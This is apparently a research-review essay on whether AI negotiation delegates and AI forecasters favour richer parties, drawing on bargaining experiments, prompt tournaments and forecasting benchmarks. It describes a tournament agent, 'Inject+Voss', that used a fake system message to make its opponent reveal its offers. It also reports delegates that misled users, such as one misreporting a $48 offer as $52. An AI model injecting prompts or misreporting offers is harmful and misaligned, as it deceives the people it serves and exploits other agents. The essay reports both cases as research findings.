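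When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, stronger models realised more of the possible surplus and accepted loss-making contracts less often. The top tier realised 98.9% of the surplus, the middle tier 96.4% and the lowest tier 91.0%. One side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of the lowest tier's negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, older models that do not reason step by step before answering. The third model in the lowest tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, does reason this way, and 2.9% of its negotiations ended in a loss-making contract.

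To find out who gets the larger share, Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's top model, GPT-5.2, with its middle model, GPT-5-mini. The buyer's average share of the surplus was:

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Buyers and sellers both do better by upgrading to a stronger model, but how much better depends on the other side's model. A buyer that switches to GPT-5.2 gains about 10 percentage points against the weaker seller and less than 3 against the stronger one. A seller that makes the same switch gains about 7 points against the weaker buyer and 14 against the stronger one. On average the seller gains more, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 got better terms as a seller partly by holding out longer, and all of these pairs still reached agreement.

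This pattern did not hold when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu paired the three top models with each other, with each model both buying and selling. Google's Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, even though two copies of it realised nearly 99% of the possible surplus when they negotiated with each other. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with 17 for the same swap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The choice of company can therefore affect a negotiator's share of the surplus about as much as the choice between a stronger and a weaker model from the same company.

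Differences in training might explain this, although Liang and Xu did not test that. Bergemann and colleagues have some evidence that training can change how a model bargains. When they trained two small open-weight models on example negotiations, the share of the surplus the models took roughly doubled. But the trained models also closed fewer deals, and further training to correct this reversed some of the gain.

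*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites Project Deal and Zhu and colleagues' experiment as early evidence of "predictable losses for the ill-equipped agent". That description fits contests between Opus and Haiku, or between GPT-4o-mini and almost any recent model, but not Qwen3-Max, whose poor results as a seller nobody would have predicted from its general ability. Anyone buying these tools would have to test them against the models they expected to face. Even then they should be cautious, because *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can change with the choice of models and how researchers set up the negotiation.

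*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models ran businesses in a simulated market. More capable models were no more likely to send misleading messages to weaker ones, and competition reduced profits most for the most capable models. Most of the other experiments involve a single negotiation between two parties, neither of whom can switch to another partner. A strong model's advantage may be harder to keep in a market where customers can go elsewhere.

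### Patience can be an instruction

Liang and Xu gave each delegate a discount factor, the measure of patience in Rubinstein's bargaining model, and told it the other side's factor. When copies of the same AI model negotiated with each other, the buyer took 71% of the surplus if it was much more patient than the seller, and 40% if it was much less patient. Theory predicted 91% and 13%. All nine AI models divided the surplus more equally than rational bargainers would have.

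Liang and Xu's analysis could explain only about 15% of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, or about 14% of the total. The analysis left out differences between companies, and because both sides always had the same model, it couldn't measure the benefit of having a better model than the other side. The negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini allow a fairer comparison of patience and model quality. Changing the two sides' patience in those negotiations moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for swapping the models.

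Telling a model to be patient costs nothing, unlike buying a better model, and it can help even a principal who is in a hurry. When Liang and Xu assumed that the principal's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions said 0.9 instead. The best setting for buyers varied by model, and some did better when told to be less patient than their principal.

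A poorer party could use this trick to make up for a weaker model, but a richer party could use it too, and Liang and Xu did not test what happens when both do. They also told each delegate the other's discount factor as a fact. In a real negotiation, the other side might not believe a claim to be patient, especially if it knew about a deadline.

Patience mattered a lot here, but instructions to bargain hard made little difference in Project Deal. The two results are hard to compare directly because the models and markets were different. One possible explanation is that asking a delegate to be tough mostly changes how it opens and phrases its offers, while a discount factor changes which offers it considers worth accepting.

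### Models understand the other side better than they use what they know

A party might use AI to learn what the other side wants instead of buying a better negotiator. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can exploit this knowledge in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. The models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The two sides cared about different things, so both could gain from trades. For example, a seller who didn't mind providing a better warranty could offer one in return for a higher price.

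In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials for each arrangement with Qwen3-235B on both sides, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. They scored each party's result from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for that party's ideal deal.

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's drop is small and might be due to chance, but the list clearly didn't help. Talks also failed more often, 22% of the time compared with 13% when neither side had a list. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks counted as zero, the buyer's gain would disappear and the seller's loss would be larger.

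The models wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and Cosentino and colleagues found that informed delegates usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly. But the sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred type of car or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

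Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each delegate list, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in return. The agreements did not become more efficient, and when both sides made these lists, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

A ranked list is less useful than knowing the other side's actual limit, and stronger models may make better use of both. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their rule-following program. They first gave the models accurate probabilities for the program's limit, urgency and toughness. This helped surprisingly little. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, it closed between 1% and 18% of the gap between their usual results and those of the best strategy the researchers could compute.

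Zhang and colleagues then revealed the actual values. Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, while GPT-4o-mini improved very little because it could not use the information. The size of this effect is uncertain, since they also report tests in which hidden information closed only a limited part of the gap even for the best models. If the pattern holds, discovering the other side's limit helps a party most when it already has a strong delegate, so having both would be a bigger advantage than the sum of their separate benefits. AI forecasters produce probabilities, which may be much less useful than actual values until delegates can use them.

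Extra computing power does not automatically help either. When Liang and Xu made GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement faster but did not get a larger share. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) reports that, in repeated negotiations, models given extra thinking sometimes did worse than the ordinary model. Models did better when they used the computing power to draft several messages and simulate the opponent's response to each. Even a few simulations helped, and the combined result was best when both sides used the method. A rich party therefore gains little from a large computing budget unless its software uses it well, and a poorer party with good software may not need to spend much.

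### How far the results carry to diplomacy

Nearly all of these negotiations were about the price of one item, or at most a quantity and a payment. A treaty on AI development might cover computing limits, inspections, deadlines and penalties, and would have to satisfy ministries and legislatures as well as the negotiators. The car sale, with its ten terms, is the experiment most like such a negotiation, and the models bargained worst in it. They struggled to trade a concession on one term for a gain on another, which is much of what diplomats do. Better software may remove some of this weakness. Bergemann and colleagues point out that in 2022 a Meta system that combined a language model with a separate planning module reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game that involves alliances among several players. However, the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a treaty negotiation.

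The experiments also provide little evidence about outside options, which directly affect the split in Nash's theory. Liang and Xu set them to zero, and so did Zhang and colleagues. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, varied them in the sale of a house that was worth at least $225,000 to the seller and up to $235,000 to the buyer. They used four small, now-outdated OpenAI models, each negotiating with a copy of itself.

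The prices the models agreed on mostly did not reflect who was in the stronger position. With background information about the house, o4-mini agreed on a median price of about $226,000 when the seller had good alternatives and plenty of time. When the seller had poor alternatives and was in a hurry, the median was $235,000, the highest price the buyer could accept. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but having a model play against itself does not test whether it would beat a weaker one.

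If newer delegates still make this mistake, it might protect a small country, because its own delegate would not negotiate as if the country were desperate and a powerful country's delegate would not use its stronger position to demand more. That protection would probably fade as models improved, because an adviser that understood the situation would tell the powerful country how much more it could demand.

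These delegates could also commit their principals without asking anyone. In diplomacy, people usually negotiate, and governments decide whether to sign. Human review should catch many of the mistakes that hurt weak delegates most, such as agreeing to a deal worse than no deal. It is less likely to catch a treaty that is acceptable but could have been better, because officials cannot see the agreement a stronger adviser would have won. None of these experiments tested a human negotiator with an AI adviser, so they cannot show how much of a model's advantage would remain when a person decides what to say.

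An average advantage is also most reliable over many deals. A company with thousands of supplier contracts can expect to benefit from it, but a state negotiating a single treaty might still get the worse deal. Two governments using recent models from different companies, such as Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, could not safely infer from general test scores which had the better negotiator. A government using a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini to negotiate could be much more confident that it would do badly.

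## Does equal access to the same AI give equal results?

If weaker models lose to stronger ones, giving both sides the same model would equalise results only if it worked equally well for everyone who used it. But people differ in how well they tell an AI delegate what to aim for and how well they decide whether to follow an AI adviser's advice.

### The same model with different instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra measured how much the instructions matter. Each participant wrote one prompt (the instructions a language model follows) for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and another for an agent selling one. If the agents failed to agree, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their two agents won.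 Before submitting their prompts, they saw examples of good and bad ones and could run as many trial negotiations as they liked.

Everyone therefore had the same goal and information. Some variation was inevitable because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. But when the researchers ran the agents against a range of counterparts, the differences in results depended on who had written each agent's prompt. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves.

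*Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it does what the user wants. Participants differed a lot in this ability. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, even though the agents had no information about who wrote their prompts. Some characteristics linked to better results in person were linked to worse results through an agent, so the people who gain from delegation may not be the ones who were already good at negotiating.

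A numerical summary of the prompts' wording explained much more of the variation, 63%. Such summaries record so much detail that they can pick up chance patterns, so the true figure may be lower. Still, the gap between 63% and 17% suggests that much of what made a prompt good or bad was not tied to the writer's measured traits. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to equalise results, because a good prompt is much easier to copy than a personality. But in a sale where only the price is at stake, copying a winning prompt gives an advantage only over people who don't use it too.

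The way a tool collects instructions may also matter. In Project Deal, people only had to answer an interviewer's questions, and their instructions had little effect on prices. Participants in the car experiment had to write a whole bargaining strategy, which is easier to do badly. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, so this problem may not disappear as the technology improves.

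### The prompts that won a tournament

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition that shows which instructions work. It drew 278 participants, of whom 197 reached the final round. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so participants could change only the prompts. The agents negotiated with each other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair, completing more than 180,000 negotiations across the whole project. They scored points for the value they won, the total value they created, the impression they left on the other agent and how quickly they reached a deal.

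MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to care only about winning. Agents with warmer prompts closed more deals, although many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. In the negotiations over several terms, warmer agents also earned more points overall, because an agent that failed to agree got only 500 of a possible 3,500 points. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more.

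The best prompts combined warmth and dominance. The "Therapist 2.0" prompt instructed the AI to build rapport above all else, and then to use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. Human negotiators often act as if they had to choose between being friendly and being firm. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) points out that a developer can set an AI agent's warmth and dominance separately and keep both steady. Developers could therefore make a balance that people find hard to strike the default.

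The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare before sending any messages. It had to work out its goals, how much each term mattered, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It then chose a strategy and kept this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the negotiations over several terms, and the second-best ratings from the other agents. Most of the prompt was standard advice from negotiation textbooks. A person with no training might not have thought to include it, but a developer could easily build it into a product for everyone.

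"Inject+Voss" relied on a more worrying kind of skill, its author's knowledge of prompt injection, which means sending an AI system text that it mistakes for legitimate instructions. The agent sent its opponent a fake system message asking it to list three offers, from opening to final, and promising that nobody else would see the answer. If the opponent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. The agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it made.

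Both sides had the same model, but one user's technical knowledge gave them an advantage like that of a seller who can see the buyer's limit. Newer models may be harder to trick than GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the weakest negotiators in later experiments. Still, equal access does little to equalize results when one side knows how to attack the shared model and the other is unaware that it needs a defence.

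Mistakes in a prompt also hurt some users more than others. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if it is treated badly. A great power could therefore still get its deal with an abrasive, badly prompted delegate, while the same delegate might drive away a small country's negotiating partner.

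### Having an AI and using it

People may also ignore the tools they receive. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered 243 people AI help in a three-player trading game. The game came from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well people played it without AI. Players hold coloured chips, most of which are worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knows the others' values. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, a trade lets them share a gain of 70 cents. Players take turns proposing swaps, for nine turns in all.

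Each group played three games with a different kind of help in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate moved for the player, who could not change the move. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and everyone in a group had the same kind of help in a given game. Players could act without help on any turn.

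| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Share of offers made with AI | Change in the group's surplus | Change in a non-user's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 | +3.9 |

The last two columns compare the results with those of groups that played without AI, in percentage points of the largest surplus the group could have achieved. Groups without AI averaged 53.7% of that surplus. The other 21% of players preferred to have no AI.

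People liked the adviser best because it left them in control, but only the delegate seemed to improve results by much. That gain is uncertain because it is statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The players without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so the comparison is less reliable than one between groups drawn from the same pool at the same time.

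In games where the AI delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer earned 21.6% more than people in games without AI, and slightly more than the players who did use it. In this game, at least, people who used AI delegates didn't profit at the expense of those who didn't. One explanation is that the delegates proposed better trades, which benefited whoever accepted them. But players chose whether to use the delegate, and those who declined may have been better at the game. Non-users gained nothing in the adviser games, even though a similar number of good AI offers were accepted there, so at least part of the apparent benefit probably reflects who chose not to use the delegate.

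*Choose Your Agent* attributes the adviser's poor results to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers the adviser recommended, and they made the trade smaller more often than they made it larger. Coaching had even less influence. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after hearing the coach's comments, and they kept 96% of their original decisions to accept or reject a trade.

This explanation is incomplete. The AI-assisted offers that other players accepted created almost as much surplus in the adviser games as in the delegate games, so the filter did not make those offers much worse. The larger difference was in the offers people made on their own, which were better in the delegate games, but the experiment does not show why. Time pressure may also have made the adviser less useful. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model used more than ten of them, which left less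 time to think about its suggestion.

The experiment gives clearer evidence that access does not guarantee use. Between 28% and 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used the AI to make an offer. Those who trusted AI more beforehand used it more. The players who wanted no AI were, on average, less confident of playing well than the others, so confidence in their own ability probably doesn't explain their choice. Governments may have better reasons to refuse AI, such as not wanting to reveal their position to a foreign company's model, but access would still not narrow a gap if they left the tool unused.

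### How much skill the software can supply

An AI agent that negotiates well might make its user's own negotiating skill unnecessary. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In one exercise, 89 students each tried to sell a property to an agent. In another, 55 students negotiated the terms of a job with an agent, shortly after a lesson on trading concessions across several terms. The agent, which used GPT-5, did at least as well as the students.

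In another exercise, a job negotiation, pairs of students captured 87% of the possible surplus on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96%. Someone who had never studied negotiation could apparently have such an agent negotiate for them and do about as well as a trained student.

However, the agents were told exactly how much each term was worth to their side, which real principals often don't know. A government might want both faster inspections and a longer transition period without knowing how much of one it would give up for the other. If it gives its agent the wrong priorities, the agent can negotiate well and still bring back a bad deal.

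*PieArena* also tested extra software around the models. One part kept track of what the other side seemed to want, and another planned each round. The software helped weaker models most. Pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents captured 86% of the surplus with it, up from 75%, while GPT-5 improved only from 96% to 97%. Several models had done significantly worse than the students, but none did once the software was added. It supplies much of what NegoMate's author had to write by hand, even for users who know nothing about negotiation.

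### Why advice helps novices in some jobs and experts in others

Studies of AI at work differ on who benefits most from the same tool. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Novices gained the most, and experienced workers gained little.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and saw no improvement on average. Owners who had been doing well did better with the adviser, but those who had been struggling did worse.

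The two jobs require different amounts of judgement from the user. A support worker with a suggested reply to a common problem can often just send it. A business owner with a list of ideas has to decide which ones suit the business and then carry them out. A negotiator using an AI adviser in treaty talks needs even more judgement, to weigh its suggestions against domestic politics and what the other delegation has said informally. If the Kenyan result also applies to treaty talks, giving every country the same adviser could widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced foreign ministries.

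### Whether delegates need skilled users less than advisers do

None of these experiments compared skilled and unskilled users with both an adviser and a delegate. Together, they suggest that a delegate depends less on its user's skill once talks have started, because the user doesn't have to recognise good advice or be bold enough to follow it. But a delegate depends more on its user before the talks. If an adviser misunderstands what the user wants, the user can notice when it makes a suggestion, while a delegate may act on the same mistake without asking.

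Keeping the user involved is a possible compromise. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models. Some delegates had only a written description of their user's preferences. Others could consult the user throughout and needed the user's consent to any deal. Delegates with an active user earned 13.7% more on average than those with only the description. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave guidance only at the start, and there was no gain when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

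So what the user contributes still matters, even with a capable delegate. But another recent AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user in these trials, and a confused or hurried person would probably add less. The gain also varied with the delegate's model. Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more with an active user, a difference that could easily be chance, which suggests that some delegates may depend less on their users.

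Consulting users also created a new problem, because delegates misled or pressured them in 14.3% of the games. One delegate, for example, reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. The users in these trials never saw the messages between the two agents. Someone with an adviser usually sees the other side's offers and could catch such an error, but someone with a delegate would have to check the record, which an organisation with more staff is more likely to do.

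On balance, delegates are the better way to help people who negotiate badly, as long as the software draws out their priorities and supplies the strategy. If users have to write their own strategy, as in the car experiment, delegation may replace unequal skill at haggling with unequal skill at writing prompts. States and companies can also buy much of the skill at writing prompts. Participants in the car experiment could test their prompts as often as they liked, and a large ministry with the same model as everyone else could run thousands of these tests against imitations of its next opponent.

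## Who gets the best tools first?

In the experiments, researchers decided who got which model. Outside them, people must buy these tools or build them. The worry about unequal access is based on the claim that incumbents will get the best ones first. Negotiation tools have no established public ranking, but the delegates that did best in the experiments ran on models that anyone could rent. Forecasting tools are easier to compare because researchers can check forecasts against what happens.

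At the end of 2026, the strongest forecasting systems with a public track record come mostly from small start-ups and are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. At least one company sells forecasts to anyone for a few dollars each. But several of the start-ups are seeking traders, company boards and governments as customers, and outsiders know very little about the systems AI laboratories and intelligence agencies use internally.

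### How good the best forecasters are

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political and economic experts and checking them against events. The experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people who predicted reliably well and called them superforecasters. AI forecasts are now usually compared with theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, makes this comparison in an ongoing test called ForecastBench.

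Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites where people bet on events or estimate their chances. For each forecast, the scorers take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The average of these squares is the Brier score. After an adjustment for how hard the questions were, ForecastBench turns it into an index:

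index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI scores 68.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50 and always being certain and right scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general language models with no special preparation score a little over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. That is much better than guessing, but an incumbent with the best forecaster in the world would still be unsure about most things that matter to it.

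In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the test could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi, a British start-up, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. Cassi's was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

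Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams that argue and revise. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

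A second objection, which matters more for the worry about access, is that a system can do fairly well on market questions by copying the market's own estimate. Forecasters see that estimate as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the results of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the price.

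Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. About two entries could have come that close by luck alone, but other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the numbers, so luck is a less convincing explanation. Ordinary models clearly relied on the market price. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

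If an incumbent pays for a forecasting system that mostly repeats public market prices, it learns nothing that the other side couldn't look up. According to Good Judgment, an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested on American interest-rate decisions did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. An incumbent would gain more from a system that could forecast without market prices, because few of the questions in a negotiation have them.

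Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human scores by pitting AI systems, or bots, against its professional forecasters each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots has done. A score of 0 would mean that the two sides did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
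| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer, the team of ten professionals beat the team of bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. Individual professionals did better than this suggests, since four finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so a party that can't get the best forecasters would gain little by pooling many mediocre ones.

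In the Metaculus Cup, an open competition held over the same summer, two AI systems beat all 600-plus human entrants for the first time. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Luck plays a big part in such contests. For example, a bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring, then dropped to around 40th partway through the summer.

These results suggest rough parity on questions that will have clear answers in the near future. They are weaker evidence about the questions that matter in negotiations over AI, where a negotiator usually wants a conditional forecast, such as how likely a rival is to slow down *if* it receives a particular concession. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Experts he spoke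 to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

Forecasters of both kinds have also repeatedly underestimated AI itself. Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that put AI's chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year at only 5%. One example proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander describes the same mistake year after year. A laboratory that knows what its next model can do may therefore be better informed when bargaining over AI than anyone who buys a forecast.

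### Who the forecasting companies serve

Cassi's success doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry, that the richest companies will have the best tools. Cassi raised £500,000 in its first funding round, according to Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised it on the deal. Seven months later it ranked above entries from Google DeepMind and xAI, which have vastly more money. The differences between the three could be due to chance, but the two richer companies' forecasters were not visibly better. Start-ups can compete because most of these systems consist of a leading laboratory's model plus software that guides it through a long research process. That also makes the start-ups dependent on the laboratories, which could raise the price of their models or build the same software.

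Small companies can still serve large institutions. In its notice, Mishcon de Reya describes Cassi's product as supporting "boards and commanders" in government, finance and critical infrastructure. Cassi's funding round brought in people with backgrounds in defence and capital markets. One of its founders, Keith Dear, used to advise the British prime minister, and the other is a former military engineer. Mishcon de Reya also repeats a claim that Cassi's forecasts beat unaided human judgement by 50%, without explaining how this was measured.

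Mantic, founded in London by a former Google DeepMind researcher and a machine-learning specialist, seems to have started with finance. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) lists the venture arm of DRW, a trading firm, among the investors in Mantic's first $4 million. According to the newsletter Prediction Desk, Mantic works with traders in ordinary financial markets and forecasts events that move prices, such as how a choice between Japanese leaders would affect bond yields. This is thin evidence about Mantic's customers, but it is consistent with DRW's investment.

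By July 2026, members of the public could buy an AI forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. The forecast cost $8, and new users got $20 of free credit. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's was the only specialised system Alexander knew of that was open to everyone, while Preseen was running a closed trial with a waiting list.

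Until recently, getting a forecast of this quality meant hiring a team of superforecasters for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars and waiting weeks, and few institutions did. A small foreign ministry that could never have justified the expense can now get a comparable forecast within hours. Large institutions gain speed and convenience, but many could already afford human forecasters, so for single questions cheap AI forecasts probably narrow the gap between large and small institutions.

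The companies' claims about trading suggest the opposite. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Neither company has published accounts that would let outsiders check these claims. Founders whose systems lost money would also be less likely to talk about it at a conference, so a few large reported gains are weak evidence of how a typical owner does.

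Even if the Kalshi claim is true, the founder did not expect to make that much again. His AI had already taken most of the easiest profits, and owners of similar systems had begun competing for the rest. Alexander also suspects that much of the profit came from speed, because a bot can examine hundreds of markets a week and a person can't. A trader can use a small advantage thousands of times before others catch up, while a government negotiating one treaty can use its advantage only once, although it doesn't face a crowd of competitors who would erode it.

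### One forecast or a hundred thousand

The people with the most to gain from AI forecasts may want far more than one, so the price of a single forecast gives a misleading picture of access. In a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic described forecasting the 2027 revenue and earnings of every company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, with and without each of 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. That makes 500 × 2 × 50 × 2, or 100,000 forecasts, which would cost $800,000 at the $8 each that Alexander paid.

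Mantic forecasts with its own agent, which it built by further training a smaller model. Mantic reports in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that the agent was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting and cost a fifteenth as much per forecast. The comparison used 200 questions, some from Mantic's own platform. Prices keep falling, which helps poorer users, but a rich user can respond by asking fifteen times as many questions for the same money.

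A government could use the same method before a negotiation. For each proposal it might make, it could forecast how every other party would act with and without it, then look for the proposal that moved them most. Nobody has shown that AI forecasts are accurate enough for this. Mantic's demonstration shows that the forecasts are affordable, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, because they concern outcomes in 2027. They are also conditional forecasts, which earlier systems did badly on.

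Building the agent also took resources that a casual user wouldn't have. Mantic began with about 848,000 numerical questions that prediction sites had settled in 2026. Removing duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and poor questions left about 3,900, so Mantic used language models to write another 45,000 from the news. During training, the agent had to search for information as it stood on a past date, without seeing the answer. Mantic estimates that these searches would have taken around nine years through ordinary public data services, so it built its own databases, including a searchable copy of every past version of Wikipedia.

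Fund managers describe the same obstacle in computerised investing, where firms have competed over prediction for decades. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* reports JP Morgan Asset Management's view that AI-assisted coding and rented computing have made it easier to start a firm. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion group of funds at Jupiter Asset Management, disagrees. He says almost anyone can now build a simple trading model, but his team has 20 years of live data that money cannot buy, and can estimate the cost of its next trade from its past ones.

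Alentorn has an obvious interest in telling investors that newcomers can't catch up, but his argument is plausible because it explains how equal access to a model can leave an old advantage in place. Dan Morillo, formerly head of stock-trading research at the hedge fund Citadel, said in 2024 that AI gives its users the consensus view, while traders make money from being different. In a negotiation, the difference would come from private information, and incumbents have more of it to feed into the model.

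### What the AI laboratories keep for themselves

AI laboratories had an early lead in forecasting dataset questions. For a time, Google DeepMind's entry was the only one ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, which covers these questions. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above them. Google DeepMind and xAI have therefore built forecasting systems about as good as any measured, whether or not they sell them. DeepMind had earlier hired human superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, so it evidently wanted such forecasts for its own decisions.

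A laboratory also has its next model before anyone else does. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If general models trail the specialised systems by about six months, as Alexander estimates, a laboratory whose private model is six months ahead of its public one could match the specialists by asking that model questions. It might do considerably better if it added the kind of software the specialists build around their models. This is an inference, since nobody outside the laboratories has scored these models on forecasting or negotiation.

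Some restrictions on access have little to do with forecasting or negotiation. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and said they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A diplomat who asks Fable to analyse a draft treaty probably gets much the same help as one who uses Mythos. Mythos might matter more to an intelligence service, because breaking into the other side's files is a surer way to learn its negotiating limits than forecasting them.

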